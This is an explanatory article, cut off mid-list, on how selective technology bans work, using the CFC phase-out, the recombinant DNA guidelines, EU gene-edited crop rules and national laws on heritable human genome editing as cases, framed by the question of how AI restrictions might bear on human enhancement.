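# Selective bans on technology, and what they suggest for limits on human enhancement if AI is restricted

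## What is a selective ban?

A selective ban is a rule that forbids some uses, methods or users of a technology while permitting others. Such rules are common. Most countries that regulate human genetics forbid doctors from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo but allow them to edit the genes of a sick adult. Sports bodies ban athletes from using some drugs that other people may take on prescription.

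Proposals to restrict advanced AI raise the question of whether similar rules would apply to human augmentation. The proposals would restrict machines that think better than any human, and some of the reasons for doing so could also apply to cognitive augmentation, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices to improve a person's memory, attention or intelligence. A halt to AI might also make augmentation more attractive as another way to achieve the same scientific and economic gains.

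### The CFC phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into commercial use in the early 1930s as a safer refrigerant than ammonia or sulfur dioxide. Manufacturers later used them as solvents and as propellants in spray cans. In 1974, as *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* recounts, the chemists Molina and Rowland showed that sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFC propellants in most aerosols in 1978, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol is one of the few treaties with universal ratification, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

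When the United States joined the treaty, it promised only to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. But the treaty included a procedure for adjusting the schedule, and member countries used it to tighten the limits as the evidence grew stronger. At Copenhagen in 1992, they agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing CFCs by 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

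Asthma inhalers were difficult to ban. The metered-dose inhaler, a pocket device that used CFCs to spray a measured dose of medicine into the mouth, was lifesaving for some patients in an acute attack. The Parties therefore allowed exemptions for uses they agreed were essential. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) put world consumption of CFCs for inhalers at some 10,000 tonnes a year, enough for around 500 million inhalers.

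*Decision IV/25*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), counts a use as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible. Even then, a country may produce CFCs for that use only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and existing stocks cannot meet the need. Each country nominates its own essential uses, a panel of experts reviews the nomination and recommends a quantity, and the annual Meeting of the Parties decides. The experts could be strict. UNEP records that when Russia nominated 212 tonnes for its inhaler makers for 2014, the medical committee at first recommended 106.

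The Parties could grant an exemption by a two-thirds majority, although up to 2005 they had decided every case by consensus. Each exemption lasted one year. The American ban of 1978 worked differently, according to *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ban listed five exempt uses and gave criteria for adding more, but had no procedure for removing a use once a substitute appeared. The FDA came to see this as a defect and fixed it in 2002.

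Meanwhile the approaching ban gave drug companies a reason to look for another propellant. They screened thousands of compounds, pooled their toxicology work on the best candidates and competed fiercely for the patents. US patent filings that mention metered-dose or dry powder inhalers were nearly flat through the 1970s and early 1980s, then climbed steeply from about 1990. The treaty cannot explain the whole rise, because there were other developments in the industry in those years, including profitable new combination drugs. But the timing is consistent with the ban having contributed. The first metered-dose inhaler with one of the new propellants went on sale in Britain in 1995.

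Substitutes alone did not end the exemption. Somebody had to decide that they were good enough, and for albuterol, the most common rescue drug, the FDA applied four conditions:

- More than one CFC-free product had to offer the same drug, for the same illness, with about the same convenience.
- Manufacturers had to be able to make enough of them.
- Adequate data had to exist from their use by American patients after launch.
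- Patients who needed the old product had to be adequately served by the new ones and other available medicines.

In 2003, an American Lung Association executive submitted a coalition's petition asking the FDA to act. In April 2005, the FDA found that albuterol met the conditions, or would in time, and set 31 December 2008 as the last day of sale. A second rule removed seven more inhaler drugs and combinations on dates staggered from June 2010 to the end of 2013 (US Government Accountability Office [GAO], 2010).

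The quantities fell quickly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued allowances for 1,820 tonnes of CFCs for 2005 and only 167 tonnes for 2007, in its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* rules for those years. By 2012, on UNEP's figures, Bangladesh, China, Pakistan and Russia together had authorisations for about 808 tonnes. UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2* lists only China for 2015, with 182.61 tonnes. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) records that the head of the treaty's secretariat congratulated the Parties at their October 2016 meeting on the final phase-out of CFCs, including those in inhalers.

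Patients paid for part of this, because the old inhalers had cheap generic versions and the newly patented replacements did not. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes research, led by the physician and health economist Anupam Jena, which found that out-of-pocket costs for the average privately insured American with asthma nearly doubled after the FDA's ban. Critics had said that the environmental gain would be minimal. The new propellants warm the climate, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024) shows the Parties discussing inhalers again, this time to find gases that warm it less.

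The ban as a whole has worked, though imperfectly. Factories, mainly in northeastern China, released new CFC-11 in breach of it, though Axios' *UN report* (2023) says these emissions have fallen significantly since 2018. The lawful use of ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, may matter more. The Protocol does not restrict this use, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of the chemicals would escape and that production would shrink. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6% of production, and production has risen. It projects that, if nothing changes, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would. Unlike inhaler makers, feedstock users did not have to justify their exemption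 every year.

The ozone layer is nevertheless on course to recover later this century. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026), unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but it could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

### Total bans, moratoria, licences and exemptions

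A total ban forbids every use of a technology, by anyone and for any reason. The Protocol came close to a total ban on CFCs, but the feedstock rule keeps it selective. An exemption permits a use that the ban's general wording would otherwise forbid. Asthma inhalers were CFC aerosols, so without an exemption they would have been banned along with CFC hairspray.

A licence is permission that an authority gives to a particular holder, usually with conditions. Each of the EPA's allowances, for example, let its holder obtain a stated quantity of CFCs and use them only for the designated purpose. The allowances determined who could continue the exempted use and on what scale.

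A moratorium is a ban meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The CFC case was the reverse, a permanent ban with a temporary exemption. Moratoria are common in human genetics. In *Human Gene Editing*, a survey of the rules around 2019, the legal scholar Rosario Isasi found that scientific and professional bodies mostly asked for a temporary halt to heritable editing, usually for safety reasons. Singapore's guidelines, for instance, forbade it until enough was known about the long-term consequences. Two countries with identical prohibitions today may have different rules later, because a ban based on safety loses its justification once the technique is safe, while a ban based on human dignity does not.

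### Where the line can run

The drafter of a selective ban has to say what separates the permitted from the forbidden. The usual choices are these:

| The line depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A factory could put CFCs in an asthma inhaler but not in a can of hairspray. |
| Technique | In many countries a clinic may choose among embryos but may not alter their genes. |
| Stage (research, trial or sale) | Dutch law permits some laboratory research on embryos but forbids a pregnancy with an altered one. |
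| Kind of user | An athlete may not take a steroid that a doctor may prescribe to other patients. |
| Kind of provider | In Britain only a clinic with a licence may test IVF embryos. |
| Measured threshold | A driver may drink alcohol up to a set concentration in the blood. |

Real rules combine several of these. The inhaler exemption depended on the purpose (treating asthma and a related lung disease), a threshold in tonnes, and the user, since developing countries had later deadlines.

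Each kind of line has its own weakness. Isasi points out that a law naming a specific technology can fall behind when scientists invent another, and that even the meaning of "embryo" becomes uncertain as laboratories learn to grow new kinds of cell structures. A line at the stage of use leaves basic science alone, and Isasi found that the most favoured position on heritable editing was to allow research but forbid using the technique to start a pregnancy. However, that research keeps adding to the knowledge needed to break the ban. A line based on purpose is easy to police when the purpose is visible in the product, as it was with inhalers, but much harder when the same pill or implant can treat one person and enhance another.

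### Instruments

Criminal law is the most severe instrument. Isasi describes its use in biomedical research as exceptional, a way for a society to express its strongest condemnation. One technical drawback is that prosecutors often have to prove intent. Canada's offence, for example, covers a person who "knowingly" makes a heritable change to an embryo. Licensing is more flexible because it lets a regulator inspect, attach conditions and withdraw permission, but it depends on a competent regulator with enough staff.

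Governments can also restrict a technology less visibly, by withholding funding or approval. They can refuse to fund an activity but leave it legal. Since 1996 the US Congress has refused federal funds for research that destroys human embryos, while private laboratories have remained free to do it. Governments can also close the route to approval, which leaves no lawful way to bring a product to patients. The European Union's rules on clinical trials prohibit any gene therapy trial that would modify a participant's "germ line genetic identity", and without trials a company cannot collect the evidence it needs to sell a treatment.

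Treaties bind governments, which must then pass their own laws. Professional rules, such as a medical society's code of conduct, bind members through reputation and the threat of exclusion. Lawyers call such voluntary rules soft law and rules that courts can enforce hard law, though Isasi stresses that the two often reinforce each other.

The CFC ban used several instruments. To make and sell a CFC inhaler in the United States in 2000, a company needed the Parties to the Montreal Protocol to renew the exemption, the FDA to approve the product and list its use as essential, and the EPA to authorize its supply of CFCs. A separate US rule banned the sale of other CFC aerosols, so a company that obtained CFCs without authorization still had few products it could legally put them in.

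### The technologies that change people

Somatic gene therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, such as those of the blood or liver. Doctors either take cells out, edit them and return them, or send the editing tool into the body. The patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy. The resulting child can carry the change throughout the body, including in the cells that will form eggs or sperm, and so can pass it on.

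CRISPR is the best-known tool for both. It pairs a protein that cuts DNA, usually Cas9, with a short strand of RNA that guides the protein to a matching stretch of the genome. The cell then repairs the cut, often making small errors that disable the gene and sometimes copying in a new sequence that scientists have supplied. Base editing, a later refinement, chemically converts one letter of the genetic code into another without cutting through both strands of the DNA. This gives more control over the result, although the editor can still act at the wrong place.

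Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their genes. A clinic fertilises several eggs by IVF, lets the embryos grow for about five days, and removes a few cells from each to test their DNA. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer. Clinics have long used such tests to avoid serious single-gene diseases. Newer tests add up the small effects of many thousands of DNA variants into a polygenic score, which estimates the chance of a common disease or predicts a trait such as height or, less reliably, intelligence. Parents can choose only among the combinations of their own genes found in a handful of embryos, which limits how much selection can achieve in one generation.

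A brain-computer interface reads or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. Some read electrical signals through the scalp with a cap of electrodes. Others need surgery to place electrodes on or in the brain, where the signal is much clearer. Software then learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements or words. Paralysed people have used such implants to move a cursor and to produce speech. So far the implants mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. A surgeon can usually switch off or remove an implant, but nobody can do the same with a gene edited in an embryo.

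## How was genetic engineering in microbes and crops restricted?

Scientists themselves asked for the first restrictions on genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from two organisms and join the pieces into one molecule, called recombinant DNA. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes every time it divided. Biologists hoped to use the method to make cheap human insulin and to study genes in a new way. But somebody could also use it to put a toxin gene, or part of a tumour virus, into a microbe that lives in people.

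### From a halt to a set of rules

At a conference in June 1973, biologists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already dropped his own plan to put tumour virus DNA into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to find that other scientists were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, for the same type of experiment.

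In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee worried mainly about the host, because most laboratories used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

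The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks from few experimental data. They wanted the moratorium to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They could not enforce it, and many scientists protested. Even so, everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

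About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the halt. Lawyers and journalists also attended. The scientists agreed that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Because early estimates would be partly guesswork, the standards would start strict and change as evidence came in.

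The principle became easier to apply when biologists at the meeting realised that they could build bacteria too weak to multiply outside a laboratory. They expected these strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

### How the NIH graded the risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the two scales the guidelines used.

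Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.

Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the DNA carrier further, until the foreign gene had no more than about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 systems met the EK2 standard and had also passed tests in animals.

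Each permitted experiment had to meet a required level on both scales. DNA from primates ranked among the riskiest material because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. A scientist who wanted to clone random fragments of it could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory, so using the safer bacteria avoided the cost of a more secure laboratory. But by January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

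The guidelines also forbade six classes of experiment altogether:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making a plant disease more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment on purpose
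- giving a microbe a drug resistance it was not known to acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the NIH's advisory committee agreed to an exception.

The ban on release also covered organisms that might be beneficial. Singer notes that scientists would eventually have to release such organisms to test and use them.

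The NIH guidelines were not law, and the agency could enforce them only on researchers it funded. Other federal agencies applied them to their own grantees, and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered bills ranging from licensing laboratories to stopping all the research until someone had assessed the risk, but passed none. Some states and cities made their own rules.

### How and why the rules loosened

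The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. The main steps, from Johnson's history and the National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* (Fredrickson was the NIH's director), were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 to January 1979 | A new version eased the requirements for K-12 and set up a procedure for further revision. |
| January 1980 | Physical containment for many K-12 experiments fell again. Many scientists now had to notify only a local committee. |
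| November 1980 | The NIH lowered containment further and simplified notification. |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts became exempt. |
| April 1982 | The guidelines remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funds, but the NIH replaced the outright prohibitions with review before the work began. |

The 1981 exemption was a large one, because about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12.

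The rules changed because scientists had come to see that foreign DNA in the K-12 strain did not create the hazards they had feared. In one well-known test, NIH researchers put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. This evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12, but it gave much less information about the experiments on the forbidden list, which few people had been able to try, and those remained under closer control.

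In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected this, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules compulsory.

### What Asilomar left out

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* says the meeting and its guidelines are generally regarded as a success. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, credit them with procedures that laboratories around the world adopted before formal regulation. Critics, including the historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, think the scientists succeeded partly by choosing a problem they could solve. The scientists treated genetic engineering as a question of laboratory accidents and did not ask whether people wanted its products,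 who would own and profit from them, or whether armies would use it.

The Asilomar statement is almost entirely about "biohazards", and mentions large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture in only one sentence, about the longer term. The people making the rules also came from a narrow range of fields. Of the fourteen members of the NIH advisory committee whom Singer lists for July 1976, thirteen worked in biology or medicine and one was a professor of public affairs.

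Defenders reply that the meeting kept to a narrow question because experiments could answer it. They can show whether a weakened bacterium survives in a gut, but not who ought to own a gene. Three and a half days were barely enough for the safety questions, and most of the social ones concerned products that did not exist yet. The process also became more open later. In December 1978 the NIH added fourteen members to the committee, six of them non-biologists, and from then on it had to publish proposed changes at least 30 days before the committee debated them in public. Outsiders also sometimes reached the same answer as the scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to examine it. The panel recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards.

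The reply is weaker on military use. In June 1982 the committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against this because a 1972 treaty already prohibited such weapons, and it thought the treaty's wording covered the new techniques. The committee was right about the law, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A clause in American funding rules would not have stopped that programme either. The critics still have a fair point, because a safety system designed for accidents offers little protection against people who intend harm.

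### Crops in Europe and the United States

People raised the social questions again when companies began growing modified plants in fields. The United States decided in 1986 that its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were sufficient. It adopted what is known as a product-based approach, under which regulators should judge a product by its characteristics rather than by how it was made.

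In practice, regulation still depended on the method used. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed a modified plant if its maker had used DNA from a plant pest. Early genetic engineers routinely did, because they used a plant-infecting bacterium to carry genes into crops. Gene editing can change a plant without leaving any such DNA in it. In 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania scientist that a mushroom he had edited with CRISPR to resist browning did not need its review.

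The European Union took a process-based approach, applying special rules to organisms made with certain techniques. Directive 2001/18, which replaced a 1990 law, covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. A company that wants to sell a genetically modified organism (GMO) must assess its environmental risks, obtain authorisation, monitor its effects and label it.

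EU lawmakers exempted some older techniques from the GMO rules, so breeders could keep using radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, as they had since the mid-twentieth century. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover mutation techniques developed mainly after 2001. Breeders therefore had to follow the GMO rules if they changed a single DNA letter with CRISPR, but not if they used radiation to cause mutations across a plant's genome.

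The American and European systems had very different results. In 2013 American farmers planted about 70 million hectares of genetically modified crops. EU farmers planted about 148,000 hectares, a record for Europe, and that area has since fallen by more than half. The EU crop was all one insect-resistant maize, MON 810, and nearly all of it was in Spain. In the United States, modified varieties now account for more than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton.

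The directive explains only part of this gap, since Spanish farmers grew the maize under the same EU law as farmers elsewhere in the EU. Public opposition was strong in much of Europe, and several governments banned MON 810 after the EU had approved it. A change to the law in 2015 made such national bans easier, and nineteen member states used it that year to ban the growing of modified crops in all or part of their territory. In effect, Europe restricted growing these crops far more than using them. It continued to import tens of millions of tonnes of soy a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified.

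### The EU's new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing made Europe's legal distinction between genetically modified and conventionally bred plants hard to enforce. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the GMO laws were not fit for plants made with certain new techniques, partly because no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from an unrelated species. The European Parliament and Council eventually responded with the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026).

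It covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places in the genome. Cisgenesis inserts DNA that breeders could in principle have brought in by crossing, because it comes from the same species or one that can be crossed with it. The regulation divides the resulting plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding, and a plant qualifies only if it stays within these limits:

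- **Small edits.** Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert no more than 20 DNA letters at a time, though it may delete any number.
- **Edits per gene.** There may be at most three such edits in each protein-coding sequence. Edits in regulatory sequences, or in the stretches of a gene that do not code for protein, do not count towards the three.
- **Borrowed DNA.** Cisgenesis may insert unbroken sequences of any length, but they must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the result already occurs in the breeders' gene pool.
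- **Total.** There may be no more than 20 changes of all kinds for each basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it could have up to 120.

Herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticide disqualifies a plant, however small the edit and whether or not the plant could have arisen naturally. Lawmakers were concerned about heavier herbicide use, resistant weeds and harm to pollinating insects.

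A breeder must have an authority verify category 1 status before planting a field trial or selling the product. After that, the law treats the plant as conventional. Seed must be labelled "NGT-1" and a public database lists each plant, but food made from these plants needs no GMO label. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, although accidental traces do not break the rules. Every other plant made with the two techniques falls into category 2 and remains a GMO, so it requires risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. Member states may still ban its cultivation.

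The old law also still covers plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with, and all modified animals and microorganisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limitations. Opponents think the reform already goes too far. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

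The EU's law on new genomic techniques still judges plants partly by how they were made. A plant with hundreds of random mutations from radiation is exempt from GMO rules, while an edited plant with one change over the limit counts as a GMO. Parliament's press release, which Europe Sun reprinted as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, presents the law as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetics, which is only partly true.

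The regulation that creates the new categories entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GMO rules. A few provisions already apply, including those for a code of conduct on plant patents and an expert group to study the patents' effects. At the end of 2026, the Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules on how breeders prove that a plant belongs in category 1.

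### Why one rule loosened and the other did not

The NIH took five years to go from strict containment of E. coli K-12 to a full exemption. The new EU categories will begin to apply 27 years after the directive and ten years after the court ruling.

The difference is partly procedural. The NIH's director could change the guidelines after a public committee meeting, and for a time did so every few months. Changing the EU's rules required a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the member states' governments, and many voters in those states disliked the technology.

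The rules also differed in how they could respond to evidence of safety. The NIH guidelines based the required containment on the estimated risk, so the requirement could fall when the estimate did. Whether the EU directive applied depended first on the technique the breeder had used. Evidence that an edited plant was safe could help that plant through the authorisation procedure, but it could not exempt edited plants in general from the procedure.

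The new regulation is easier to update. The Commission may adjust the numerical limits without a new law if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce. It cannot use this power to extend the regulation to edited animals.

However, some restrictions do not depend on safety evidence. The regulation lets governments keep banning category 2 crops partly because cultivation is an issue with "strong national, regional and local dimensions". A country that bans a crop for that reason has no obvious reason to lift the ban when researchers find the crop harmless.

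## What does the law forbid in human genetics, and what does it allow?

Laws on human genetics mainly forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. They differ much more on laboratory research with embryos. Most governments regulate somatic gene therapy under the ordinary rules for new medicines. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease.

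### A survey of 106 countries

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues searched 106 countries for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm, and found such documents in 96 (*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, 2020). They checked whether each country allows clinics to use a modified embryo to start a pregnancy, and whether it allows laboratories to modify embryos purely for research. The table combines their figures with the breakdown of laboratory rules in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

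| Position of the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outright | 70 | 19 |
| Forbidden, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Expressly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy, or an unclear one | 21 | 62 |

The five countries with possible exceptions for a pregnancy were Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. The eleven that expressly permitted laboratory editing included Britain, China, Japan and the United States.

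The survey counts a guideline with no penalties the same as a criminal offence, so it shows how many governments had taken a position but not how many could punish a doctor who ignored it. Two of the four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, and their results differed markedly from those of earlier surveys. But their *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* quotes the relevant legal passages country by country, so readers can check the classification.

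Some positions may have changed since 2020. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines listed conditions for heritable editing research, and lawyers disagreed about whether the country's health law forbids it. In late 2026, participants in a national dialogue in Pretoria were still examining whether South Africa should ever allow the practice.

### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. It is the only binding international agreement on human rights in biomedicine that deals with changing the human genome. By 2022, 29 countries had ratified it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Britain and Germany have not ratified it.

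Article 13 allows an intervention intended to modify a person's genome only if it has a preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose and does not aim to change the genome of any descendants.

The second condition depends on the doctor's aim. Chemotherapy can damage the DNA in a patient's sperm, and a somatic gene therapy might accidentally reach the ovaries. Article 13 forbids neither, because the doctor is not trying to change the DNA of the patient's children.

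The first condition applies even when nobody will inherit the change, so a consenting adult in a country bound by the treaty may not have a gene edit purely for enhancement. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) defines a preventive intervention as one that aims to avoid a disease or disorder, with "disease" and "disorder" defined by internationally accepted medical standards such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. On this reading, a doctor could edit a healthy adult's genes to prevent heart disease but not to improve a normal memory.

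Lawyers have disagreed about how much Article 13 forbids. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019), in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, argued that commentators often misread the treaty. In 2022 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee took the opposite view, at least for reproduction, saying that nobody may use eggs, sperm or embryos for procreation after an intervention meant to change descendants. Laboratory research on such cells remains possible if an ethics or regulatory body approves it. The committee also decided that the conditions for amending the article were not met.

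These clarifications supplement the treaty's explanatory report but do not change the treaty's text, so scholars can still dispute them. However, they come from the body that the member states made responsible for re-examining the article. The treaty leaves penalties to each country.

### The American budget rider

The United States has no federal law that specifically makes heritable genome editing a crime. Congress blocks it through the FDA's budget. A company or doctor who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the agency treats an edited embryo as such a product. Since December 2015, a rider (a clause attached to a bill on another subject) has stopped the FDA from considering any application to create or modify an embryo so that it carries a heritable genetic change.

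Normally, a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to review these applications, trials could have started by default. The rider therefore forbids the agency even to acknowledge them. Any such submission is "deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start. This wording is quoted in a letter from the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC, 2023), a Southern Baptist body that supports the rider.

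*The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) noted that the first rider would expire at the end of that fiscal year. Congress has kept renewing it, though it came close to lapsing in 2019. Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, left the rider out of the draft bill for fiscal 2020. Robert Aderholt, the Republican who had introduced it in 2015, proposed an amendment to restore it. He said editing embryos had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences", as Scientific American reported.

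Opponents of the rider replied that the FDA could judge those unknowns, as it does for other new treatments. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the rider blocked every application regardless of merit. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019), she and Bishop accepted the amendment anyway. Bishop had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted.

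Congress still relies on the rider. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House passed a fiscal 2027 spending bill that includes it again. The rider works like a moratorium that Congress extends every year, but it has no scientific condition for ending. Legislators can renew it without deciding whether heritable editing is wrong in principle or only too dangerous for now.

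The rider also does not restrict laboratory research. In 2017, scientists in Oregon reported using CRISPR on human embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease. This was lawful because they used no federal money and did not try to start a pregnancy.

### Britain's licensing law

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The act also lists things that no licence can authorise. Since an amendment in 2008, these have included placing in a woman any embryo that is not a "permitted embryo".

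A permitted embryo must come from an egg and sperm that developed in the bodies of a woman and a man. Nobody may have altered the DNA of the egg, the sperm or the embryo, or added cells to the embryo. A doctor who breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison. The definition does not mention CRISPR or any other tool, so it has covered base editing since scientists invented it.

The HFEA can still license research. In February 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit donated embryos to learn which genes an embryo needs in its first week. The law barred her team from transferring any of the embryos to a woman.

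The act also lets clinics test embryos only for a few purposes, such as avoiding a serious inherited illness or finding a tissue match for a sick sibling, so they may not use tests to select for height or intelligence. The United States has no comparable federal rule.

### China's and Japan's criminal laws

China and Japan passed criminal laws after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. At the time, China had only ministry regulations from 2003 on the subject, and a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* (Cook) cites a Chinese commentator who thought the conviction had stretched the law.

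An addition to Article 336 of China's criminal code, in force since March 2021, forbids implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal, and implanting edited or cloned animal embryos in a person. The offence applies only if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases. The article does not forbid editing embryos in a laboratory.

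Japan's guidelines already forbade researchers to implant edited embryos, but violations carried no penalties, according to Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025). In July 2026, parliament passed a law regulating the handling of genome-edited human embryos, which takes effect on 24 July 2027. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published the text with an official notice, *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について（通知）* (2026).

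Article 3 of the law forbids transferring a genome-edited embryo, egg or sperm into the womb of a woman or an animal. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both. The only exemption is for transfers to an animal in which a placenta could not begin to form.

The law defines its terms more fully than the Chinese article does. It covers embryos that scientists edit directly, embryos made from edited eggs or sperm, and every embryo that results when one of these divides. It includes techniques that change a DNA sequence without cutting it. The cabinet can extend it, without a new law, to other techniques that affect how genes are expressed.

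Article 3 would not literally cover an artificial womb, because the law defines a womb as the internal reproductive organs of a woman or a female mammal. Nobody can yet grow a human baby in an artificial womb, and research on the embryo would still have to follow the law's other rules.

Those rules allow scientists to create and study edited embryos under supervision:

1. The scientist sends the government a plan that describes the research, the method and the number of embryos.
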